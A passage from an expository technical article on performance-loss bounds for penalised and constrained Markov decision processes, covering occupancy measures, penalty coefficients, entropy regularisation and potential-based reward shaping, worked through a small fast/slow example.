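# Performance-loss bounds for reward-penalised Markov decision processes

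## Markov decision processes, penalties and ways to measure the loss

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. At each step, an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The MDP is the basic model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and in much of operations research.

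A designer usually cares about more than reward. A warehouse robot should move goods quickly, but also save its battery and keep clear of people. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something unwanted, or leave the reward unchanged and limit the total amount of unwanted behaviour. Either way, the robot usually collects less reward. A performance-loss bound is a theorem showing that this loss cannot exceed a certain amount, given facts about the problem such as the size of the penalty or the strictness of the limit.

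### Return, cost and discounting

A finite MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and a distribution ρ over starting states. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its return, or value, is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

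The discount factor γ is below 1, so the same reward counts for less at each later step. Since no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It appears in most of the bounds because a small loss repeated at every step adds up over roughly that many steps.

The cost c(s,a), also between 0 and 1, measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as energy use or time spent in a dangerous state (a cost of 1 for each such step). V_c(π) is the same discounted sum with c in place of r, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two sums as a matching pair.

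Most of the definitions can be checked by hand on an MDP with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9. At each step, "fast" earns reward 1 at cost 1, and "slow" earns reward 0.6 at cost 0. Always playing fast gives return 10 and cost 10, while always playing slow gives return 6 and cost 0.

Researchers state their theorems in several conventions, and the constants change when converting between them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies the return by 1−γ, so the always-fast policy scores 1 instead of 10. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses undiscounted episodes of H steps, where H roughly corresponds to 1/(1−γ). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) keeps the discount but treats the constrained quantity as a second reward that must stay above a floor.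 Replacing c by 1−c turns a ceiling of b on cost into a floor of 1/(1−γ) − b on that second reward.

### The occupancy measure

Much of the theory rests on a change of variables. Instead of describing a policy by what it does in each state, one can describe it by where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of π is the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair:

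μ(s,a) = (1−γ) × [ Pr(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ Pr(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² Pr(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Return is then a weighted sum of rewards, and the derivation takes three steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so V_r(π) is the total over t of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t. That expected reward is the sum over all pairs (s,a) of Pr(sₜ=s, aₜ=a) × r(s,a). Swapping the two sums, which is legitimate because rewards are bounded, collects all the discounted probabilities of one pair in front of its reward:

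V_r(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all pairs (s,a)

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the finite-horizon version of this argument, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives the discounted version for continuous states. The same formula holds for V_c with c in place of r. In the example, an agent that plays fast half the time has an occupancy of 0.5 on each action, so its return is 10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 8 and its cost is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

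Return is linear in μ, but in general it is not linear in the action probabilities π(a|s), because changing an action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the other states. This difference disappears when there is only one state, which is one way the example is easier than the general case. If the agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then follows either π₁ or π₂ permanently, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. By linearity, its return and cost are also averages. An ordinary policy can match the mixture exactly by playing action a in state s with probability μ(s,a) divided by the total occupancy of s.

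Not every set of shares is possible, since the agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. The shares must satisfy a flow condition in every state s:

Σ μ(s,a) over a = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′) over (s′,a′)

Every non-negative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The equations are also linear, so an MDP with a limit on V_c becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly for small numbers of states and actions.

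The factor 1/(1−γ) is easy to leave out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines occupancy with a factor of 1−γ, as above, but then equates the full discounted return with the sum of occupancy times reward, without dividing by 1−γ. Taken literally, this formula means that no cost in the fast/slow example could exceed 1, so a budget of 5 would never bind.

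### Penalties and budgets side by side

The two ways of discouraging a cost lead to two optimisation problems:

- Penalised: maximise V_r(π) − λV_c(π), for a fixed coefficient λ ≥ 0.
- Constrained: maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b, for a fixed budget b.

The problem with a cost constraint is called a constrained MDP (CMDP). The penalised problem is still an ordinary MDP, with reward r − λc, because V_r − λV_c equals the return computed from r − λc. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that this identity requires reward and cost to share the same discount factor.

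In the penalised problem, the designer sets the exchange rate λ between cost and reward, which determines the total cost, whereas in the constrained problem the designer sets a budget for the total cost, which determines the exchange rate as a Lagrange multiplier. With λ = 0.3, always fast scores 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 in the penalised problem, while always slow still scores 6. The agent that plays fast still earns a return of 10 before the penalty. From here on, performance loss means loss of V_r, the return before any deduction for cost.

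If the agent in the example plays fast with probability p, its return is 6 + 4p and its cost is 10p. Adding a budget of b = 5 limits p to at most one half, so the best policy plays fast half the time, for a return of 8 and a cost of 5.

That policy has to randomise because the two deterministic policies here are always fast, which breaks the budget, and always slow, which earns only 6. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Vaswani and colleagues note that a CMDP may need a stochastic policy, but never one whose action probabilities change over time.

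The budget also limits the cost only on average. By symmetry, half of all runs under the best policy have a discounted cost above 5. A designer who needs the limit to hold on every run, or at every step, must formulate a different problem. Expected total cost is one of seven kinds of constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. It is among the most popular because V_c has the same structure as V_r, so the same tools apply to both.

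Penalties remain attractive because any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle them, and where the harm has a known price, as fuel does, that price largely determines λ. Without such a price, the coefficient is hard to set. Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning it can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, since there is no simple relation between the coefficient and the cost of the resulting policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows how sensitive the results can be in an experiment on a simulated robot task called Ant-Circle. Agents trained with a coefficient of 1 pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) concludes that constraints are the more natural way to state a safety requirement.

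Laidlaw and colleagues are more sceptical of constrained learning, which in their view only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. Their objection holds when the cost signal is wrong, because a budget on the wrong quantity gives no protection. But when the cost measures what matters, a limit such as "at most five units of risk" is easier to state and check than an exchange rate between risk and reward.

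The standard source on constrained MDPs is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. He had in mind engineering systems where one controller must minimise delays and the probability of loss while maximising throughput. The publisher's contents list includes occupation measures (another name for occupancy measures), linear programmes and the Lagrangian approach. Most of the papers above cite the book for the basic facts.

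### Four quantities that go by the name of loss

OPT is the best return without any constraint, and OPT(b) is the best return within a budget b. In the example, OPT is 10 and OPT(5) is 8. "Loss" can mean any of four things, depending on the paper.

| Quantity | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the constraint | OPT − OPT(b) | How much return does the budget rule out, even for a perfect planner? |
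| Suboptimality of a policy π | OPT(b) − V_r(π) | How far does this policy fall short of the best one allowed? |
| Violation of a policy π | V_c(π) − b, or 0 if that is negative | By how much does this policy overspend? |
| Regret over K episodes | OPT(b) − V_r(π_k), added up over episodes k = 1 to K | How much return did the agent give up while it was learning? |

The price of the constraint in the example is 10 − 8 = 2, whatever algorithm is used. Suppose a learning algorithm returns a slightly conservative policy that plays fast 40% of the time, for a return of 7.6 and a cost of 4. Its total shortfall against the unconstrained optimum is 2.4, of which 2 is the price of the constraint and 0.4 is suboptimality. More data or a better algorithm can remove the suboptimality, but only a larger budget can reduce the price of the constraint.

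Suboptimality means little unless it is reported with violation. A policy that plays fast 60% of the time earns 8.4, so its suboptimality is −0.4, but its cost of 6 exceeds the budget. Theorems about learned policies therefore usually bound both numbers. Vaswani and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, distinguish relaxed feasibility, where suboptimality and violation may each be as large as a small ε, from strict feasibility, where the violation must be zero. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) handles negative suboptimality by comparing a policy that exceeds the budget with the best return available at the budget it actually used. By that standard the 60% policy has a violation of 1 and a reward gap of 0, since OPT(6) is also 8.4.

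Regret adds up the loss over the whole course of learning, with each complete run counted as one episode. An agent that plays slow for 50 episodes before it finds the best policy loses 2 in each, so its regret is 100, even though its final policy is optimal. Here too, negative terms can cancel positive ones and hide violations. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that alternates between an unsafe policy and an overly safe one. If the agent in the example plays always fast in odd episodes and always slow in even ones, its average return is 8 and its average cost is 5. Over 100 episodes, its regret and summed overspending are both zero, even though it exceeds the budget by 5 in every odd episode.

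Efroni and colleagues had already distinguished this weak, signed measure from a strong one that adds up only the positive parts. On the strong measure, the alternating agent has a regret of 100 and a total violation of 250. The weak measure suits training in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody and only the final policy matters. The strong measure is the relevant one when a real vehicle is learning, because driving too cautiously one day does not undo a crash the day before.

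Terminology varies between papers. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses "regret" for the shortfall of a single policy, which is called suboptimality above. Work on fair decisions calls the loss caused by the constraint the "price of fairness" and defines it as either a difference or a ratio. *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback* (2026) uses the difference and proves that a player loses at most α(1 − 1/m) by guaranteeing each of m actions a probability of at least α/m. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) uses the largest fraction of utility lost over all instances of a problem.

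Applied work also reports the loss as a percentage. In *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a rule against randomised policies, meant to ensure that patients in the same state receive the same treatment, reduced the expected reward by 5.75% on average. Percentages are easier to compare across problems than absolute differences, but they depend on where the reward scale has its zero. In the fast/slow example, the loss is 2, or 20% of the unconstrained return. Adding 1 to every reward changes the returns to 20 and 18, so the same loss of 2 is now 10% of the unconstrained return.

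Experimenters rarely know OPT or OPT(b), so they compare trained agents. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe learning from camera images, an agent that ignores costs provides the upper reference for reward, and tighter cost limits gave lower rewards. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) divides the percentage drop in cost by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to an unconstrained agent. The best policy for the fast/slow example would score 2.5, because it removes half the cost and loses a fifth of the return. The reward gap between two trained agents equals the price of the constraint plus the constrained agent's suboptimality, minus the unconstrained agent's suboptimality. A poorly trained unconstrained agent can therefore make the price look smaller than it is.

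## How much return a fixed penalty can cost

An agent that maximises r − λc gives up reward only when it saves enough cost in exchange, which limits how much reward it can lose. Let π* be a policy with the highest return, and let π_λ be a policy that maximises V_r − λV_c. No policy beats π_λ on the penalised score, and that includes π*:

V_r(π_λ) − λV_c(π_λ) ≥ V_r(π*) − λV_c(π*)

Moving the returns to one side and the costs to the other gives the basic inequality:

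V_r(π*) − V_r(π_λ) ≤ λ [V_c(π*) − V_c(π_λ)] ≤ λ/(1−γ)

The reward lost is at most λ times the reduction in discounted cost. The second step holds because every discounted cost lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, and it also holds with any other policy in place of π*.

In the fast/slow example from the previous section, fast earns 1 − λ per step after the penalty and slow earns 0.6. At λ = 0.5 the agent plays slow, so its return drops from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. The bound is 0.5 × 10 = 5. At λ = 0.4 the two actions tie, and if the agent chooses slow, it again loses 4, which equals the bound. Therefore, no smaller multiple of λ/(1−γ) bounds the loss in every MDP.

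A designer can compute the cruder bound λ/(1−γ) before training, but it can be far larger than the actual loss. At λ = 0.3 the bound is 3, although the agent still plays fast and loses nothing. Once λ reaches 1 the bound is useless, because no policy can lose more than 1/(1−γ).

### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

A cost penalty only ever lowers the reward. Measurement errors and rounding can push it either way, and a more general bound covers them. Suppose the agent optimises a reward r̂ that differs from r by at most ε for every state and action. The return of any fixed policy then changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). If π̂ is the best policy for r̂, its loss on the true reward splits into three parts:

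V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) = [V_r(π*) − V_r̂(π*)] + [V_r̂(π*) − V_r̂(π̂)] + [V_r̂(π̂) − V_r(π̂)]

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1−γ), and the middle one is at most zero because π̂ is optimal for r̂. So the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

An MDP with one state and two actions attains this bound. Let the true rewards be 0.5 + ε for action A and 0.5 − ε for action B, and let r̂ be 0.5 for both. The agent may then choose B, which loses 2ε at every step. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the return falls from 6 to 4, and this loss equals the bound, 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. If A's true reward is slightly lower, r̂ can be strictly higher for B with almost the same loss, so the example does not depend on how the agent breaks ties.

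For a penalised reward r̂ = r − λc, the general bound with ε = λ gives 2λ/(1−γ), twice the basic inequality's bound. Adding λ/2 to every penalised reward removes the extra factor of 2. This raises every policy's score equally, so the agent's choice stays the same, but the shifted reward differs from r by at most λ/2, and the general bound becomes λ/(1−γ). The loss therefore depends on the spread of the errors in the reward, not on any constant error.

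Errors in the transition probabilities can change a policy's value more than errors in the rewards, because one wrong transition affects all later rewards. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that a transition error of β shifts the value by up to β/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in every reward changes the value by at most 0.1, while a transition error of the same size could change it by up to 10.

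### Imperfect optimisers and approximate values

Both bounds assume that the agent finds the exact optimum of the objective it is given. If its policy π̂ instead falls short of the best penalised score by δ, the same rearrangement gives

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ λ [V_c(π*) − V_c(π̂)] + δ

A small optimisation error δ can change the policy completely when two policies have similar penalised scores. At λ = 0.39, always fast scores 6.1 and always slow scores 6. An optimiser with an error of 0.1 may therefore choose always slow and lose 4 units of return, whereas an exact optimiser would lose none. This loss equals the upper limit given by the inequality, 0.39 × 10 + 0.1 = 4.

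Many algorithms estimate V*(s), the best return obtainable from each state s, and then act greedily, choosing the action that maximises the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves that if the estimate V̂ is within ε of V* in every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) from any starting state. This improved Bertsekas's earlier bound by a factor of γ.

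The proof starts from the state z where the greedy policy loses most. Call this loss L, and let a be an optimal action in z and b the greedy one. Under V̂, b has at least as high a value as a. Replacing V̂ by V* changes the value of each action by at most γε, so if the agent acts optimally afterwards, b is worse than a by at most 2γε. Following the greedy policy from the next state on adds a loss of at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

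If the rewards used to choose actions are also wrong by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ). For algorithms that estimate a value for each state-action pair instead of each state, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ).

The ε in these results is an error in a value, which already adds up rewards over the whole horizon, and the bound multiplies it by the horizon again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a 1% error in values can lead to a policy error of up to 198%, which is what the formula gives at γ = 0.99, and calls this "pessimistic but finite". With non-negative rewards, though, no policy can lose more than 100% of the optimal value, so a bound of 198% excludes no policy. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only when the value error is below about half a per cent.

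Measuring ε requires knowing V*, but Singh and Yee note that ε can be bounded without it. If one more round of dynamic programming changes no estimate by more than κ, then ε is at most κ/(1−γ). They also warn that a small loss in discounted return can still be a serious failure. In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, that reward is worth about 0.00003 at the start when γ = 0.9, so a policy that never reaches the goal is still very close to optimal by this measure.

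Later papers have extended the greedy bound to objectives that account for risk as well as the average outcome. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves it for the entropic risk measure, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) does so for a wider class of risk measures. The bound is still 2γε/(1−γ), because the proof uses only two properties of an average: it does not fall when every outcome improves, and adding a constant to every outcome changes the average by the same amount.

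### Why small penalties are free and larger ones are not

The action gap, unlike these bounds, explains why the fast/slow agent loses nothing at λ = 0.39 but 4 at λ = 0.41. It is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best, assuming optimal play afterwards. In the example, always playing fast is worth 10, and playing slow once and then fast is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, so the gap is 0.4.

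A policy is optimal in an MDP exactly when taking a different action once and then returning to the policy never improves it. Under a penalty, such a deviation lowers the return by at least the action gap and lowers the penalty by λ times the cost it avoids. One slow step reduces the cost by 1, so the always-fast policy remains optimal until λ reaches 0.4.

With several states, one action can save much more than 1, because it may lead to a part of the MDP where costs are permanently lower. The saving is still at most 1/(1−γ), so if Δ is the smallest positive action gap in any state, the loss is zero whenever λ < (1−γ)Δ. (If several policies share the highest return, the argument applies to the one with the lowest cost.) Suppose the robot must commit at the start to fast or slow for the whole run. The action gap is then 10 − 6 = 4, ten times larger than before, but choosing slow also saves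 ten times as much cost, so the robot still switches at λ = 0.4, which is exactly (1−γ) × 4.

Beyond the threshold the return falls in jumps. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them always maximises the penalised reward, so raising λ has no effect until another policy overtakes the current one. A third action, "medium", with reward 0.9 and cost 0.5, adds a second jump to the example:

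| Penalty coefficient | Best action | Return | Cost | Loss | λ × cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 0.2 | fast | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| λ between 0.2 and 0.6 | medium | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| λ above 0.6 | slow | 6 | 0 | 4 | more than 6 |

At each jump the old and new policies have the same penalised return, so the return lost equals the current λ times the cost saved. The total loss is 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. The basic inequality is exact at the first jump but loose later, because it multiplies the whole saving by the current λ, even though half of that saving came at λ = 0.2.

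### Raising the penalty

The table also shows cost and return falling together as λ rises, and this holds in every MDP. Take two coefficients λ₁ < λ₂ with optimal policies π₁ and π₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own coefficient. Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁) [V_c(π₁) − V_c(π₂)] ≥ 0

so the larger penalty cannot lead to a higher cost. Putting this back into the separate inequalities brackets the return lost by moving from λ₁ to λ₂:

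λ₁ × (cost saved) ≤ V_r(π₁) − V_r(π₂) ≤ λ₂ × (cost saved)

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 in the three-action example reduces cost by 5 units and return by 3, which is within the bounds of 2.5 and 3.5 on the loss of return.

Trained agents do not always follow this pattern. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, penalised motor torque in six simulated robot tasks, using fixed coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. On the HalfCheetah task, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cut average torque from 37.8% to 13.9%, as the theory predicts, and reward fell from 2,989.5 to −0.4. But on the Swimmer task, the agent with λ = 0.00001 used more torque than the unpenalised agent (37.4% instead of 30.4%) and earned less reward (65.1 instead of 94.4). An exact optimiser would lose reward only if it also reduced torque, so the drop almost certainly comes from training and not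 from the penalty. On the Humanoid task, the agent with λ = 0.1 earned 1,151.8 while the unpenalised agent earned only 617.1 at almost the same torque, so the unpenalised agent must have been far from its optimum. In experiments like these, the optimisation error δ can easily be larger than the loss that the theorems describe.

### Everett's theorem

The basic inequality also connects penalties with budgets. Set the budget b equal to V_c(π_λ), the cost that the penalised optimum happens to incur. For any other policy π within that budget,

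V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π_λ) + λ [V_c(π) − b] ≤ V_r(π_λ)

so π_λ has the highest return of all policies that cost no more than it does. Everett proved this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), for arbitrary functions on an arbitrary set and with any finite number of constraints. His paper calls the method "fail-safe", because any solution it finds is a true solution, although it may not find one for every problem.

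In the three-action example, setting λ = 0.3 gives a policy with a return of 9 and a cost of 5. Everett's theorem guarantees that no policy with a cost of 5 or less has a return above 9. In the terms of the previous section, the suboptimality at that budget is zero, and the whole loss of 1 is the price of the constraint. With an imperfect optimiser, the theorem guarantees only that no policy within the same budget has a return more than δ above that of the policy found.

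Under the theorem, the designer cannot choose the budget first. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, note that for many practical problems no coefficient produces exactly the required cost. Everett's procedure tries one set of coefficients after another until the cost comes close enough to the budget, and Brooks and Geoffrion show how to choose the next set by solving a linear programme. They also relax Everett's condition so that a constraint with a coefficient of zero need not use up its whole budget.

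### Entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation is a common penalty in reinforcement learning that is unrelated to safety. It rewards an agent for acting randomly, which encourages exploration and makes the optimisation easier. At each step the agent receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its action probabilities in the current state. The entropy is 0 when one action is certain and log|A| when all |A| actions are equally likely, so the bonus is equivalent to a penalty for choosing actions unevenly. This penalty depends on the policy itself, not just on the state and action.

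The basic inequality also holds with τ in place of λ. The regularised optimum π_τ does at least as well as π* on the regularised objective, so its return is lower than that of π* by at most τ times its extra entropy. That extra entropy is at most log|A| per step, so the loss in return is at most τ log|A|/(1−γ).

This linear bound is usually much larger than the actual loss. In the two-action example, the regularised optimal policy takes the slow action with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.4/τ)), and its loss is 4 times that probability. At τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.072 and the bound is 0.69. Halving τ to 0.05 halves the bound but reduces the loss more than fiftyfold, to 0.0013.

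Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this exponential decay is general. Converted to returns without the factor 1−γ that they use, their theorem for τ ≤ 1 is

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_τ) ≤ 2/(1−γ)² × τ^(−C) × e^(−Δ(1/τ − 1))

Δ is again the smallest positive action gap, and C is at most log|A|/(1−γ). The theorem requires every state to have a positive chance of being reached. Müller and Cayci's proof follows the regularised optimum as τ shrinks. As 1/τ grows, the logarithm of each action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A non-optimal action's advantage approaches minus its gap, so its probability shrinks roughly like e^(−gap/τ). The loss is at most a constant times the share of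 time spent on such actions. Müller and Cayci also prove a lower bound with the same exponent Δ/τ, so the upper bound can be improved by at most a factor polynomial in 1/τ.

Those polynomial factors can be enormous at ordinary values of τ, as the two-action example shows:

| τ | Actual loss | Linear bound | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.69 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.35 | 1 × 10⁸ |
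| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.035 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The old linear bound gives the better guarantee until τ falls to about 0.01. The exponential theorem explains why small amounts of regularisation do so little harm, but it is not very useful for choosing τ. Using it also requires knowing Δ, which normally means solving the MDP first.

The fast decay depends on using entropy as the regulariser. Müller and Cayci show that some other regularisers give only polynomial decay. With a logarithmic barrier, whose penalty rises more and more steeply as an action's probability approaches zero, the loss shrinks only in proportion to τ.

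Less regularisation also slows down the algorithms that rely on it, so the best τ depends on the available computing time. For natural policy gradient, a standard method for improving a policy step by step, Müller and Cayci show that a suitable τ makes the total error after k steps shrink roughly exponentially in √k, compared with (log k)/k in earlier analyses. Without any regularisation, the same method with exact gradients converges even faster, exponentially in k. Exploration is therefore a stronger reason to use entropy than the final rate of convergence.

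Entropy regularisation also removes the threshold below which a cost penalty causes no loss of return, since the agent takes every action with some positive probability. The same randomness makes large penalties less effective. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that when an entropy-regularised agent is penalised for entering failure states, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained optimum exactly, although large penalties come arbitrarily close. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the agent's most probable action in each state matches that of the constrained optimum.

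## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent. Designers use it when the true reward is so rare that the agent seldom finds it by chance. Every penalty in the previous section can reduce the agent's return if it is large enough, but potential-based shaping adds rewards and penalties of any size without changing which policy is best.

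Careless shaping can lead an agent away from the intended behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to the result quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this pair of steps for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

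The remedy is to take the bonus back whenever the agent loses the progress it was rewarded for. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The designer chooses a bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds the following term to every reward:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then optimal for r + F if and only if it is optimal for r. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace this result to Porteus (1975).

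The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Taking expectations gives

V_{r+F}(π) = V_r(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The policy has no influence on the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

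Potential-based shaping also preserves the difference in return between any two policies, so a policy within δ of the best shaped return is also within δ of the best true return. Action gaps do not change either, because the value of every action in state s falls by the same Φ(s). Cost budgets are unaffected as long as the designer shapes only the reward. If the designer shapes the cost instead, every policy's V_c falls by E[Φ(s₀)], and the budget must fall by the same amount.

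### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, no other form of added reward preserves the best policy under all transition dynamics and rewards. Other forms may still preserve it in particular cases.

The fast/slow example has only one state, so a potential-based term is (γ − 1)Φ whichever action the agent takes. A penalty of 0.3 for playing fast and 0 for playing slow is therefore not potential-based, yet the agent still plays fast and loses nothing. If slow earned 0.8 instead of 0.6, the same penalty would make slow look better (0.8 versus 0.7), and the agent would switch to slow and lose 2 units of return.

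A short construction produces such a failure for any other form. Suppose that F depends only on the states before and after a move, and that episodes end in a state z. The agent can go from s to z directly, for a shaping reward of F(s,z), or through another state u, for F(s,u) + γF(u,z). If the two totals are equal for every s and u, then F(s,u) = F(s,z) − γF(u,z), which is the potential-based form with Φ(s) = −F(s,z). If they differ by D for one pair of states, the counterexample has a positive true reward smaller than D on the first step of the route with less shaping reward, and zero true reward everywhere else. That route is the best one, but the shaped agent takes the other. If F also depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same next state give a simpler counterexample, as in the fast/slow case.

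The construction relies on a free choice of transitions. According to the *Reward Shaping* notes, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves a similar converse under weaker assumptions about the transitions. More changes to the reward are safe when the task is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

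### Bounded potentials and the ends of episodes

Every potential is bounded in a finite MDP, but with infinitely many states a potential can be unbounded, and shaping can then change the best policy. For example, in an endless corridor with Φ = γ⁻ⁿ at position n, walking forwards earns a shaping reward of 0 at every step, while standing still at position 0 earns γ − 1 per step, a discounted total of −1. Shaping therefore favours walking by 1, because the last term of the sum does not vanish when walking.

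The same term causes a problem when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of N steps sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions influence the final state s_N, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the best policy.

Suppose γ = 1, the starting state has potential 0, and the agent can finish in one of two ways. Ending A has reward 1 and potential 0, while ending B has reward 0.5 and potential 1. The shaped return is 1 for A and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for B, so the agent picks B and gets 0.5 less of the original reward. Grześ gives a more extreme example, in which one ending has reward 0 and potential 1,000 and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped agent prefers the ending with reward 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

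Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero solves the problem. In the example with A and B, the shaped returns become 1 and 0.5, and the agent picks A. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), which only moves the unwanted term back by one state. With a terminal potential of zero, the last shaping reward is −Φ(s_{N−1}), which removes the potential the agent has built up. The zero-potential rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state reached at the time limit counts as terminal in that episode, even if it has its usual potential in others.

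Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant k to every reward is the same as using the constant potential k/(γ − 1). This leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. In an episodic task, however, the terminal potential must be zero, so the bonus is no longer potential-based, and a positive k gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) raises this problem for reward functions written by language models. Bonuses for each step can favour longer runs, and even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which run is best.

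### Penalties that are only partly a potential

Many added rewards are close to the potential-based form without matching it exactly. Let F be any added reward or penalty, choose a bounded potential Φ, and call what is left over the remainder e:

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + e(s,a,s′)

The potential shifts every return equally, so only the remainder can change the agent's choice. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the shaped return, and let w be the range of the remainder, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. The perturbation bound from the previous section, applied to the remainder alone, gives

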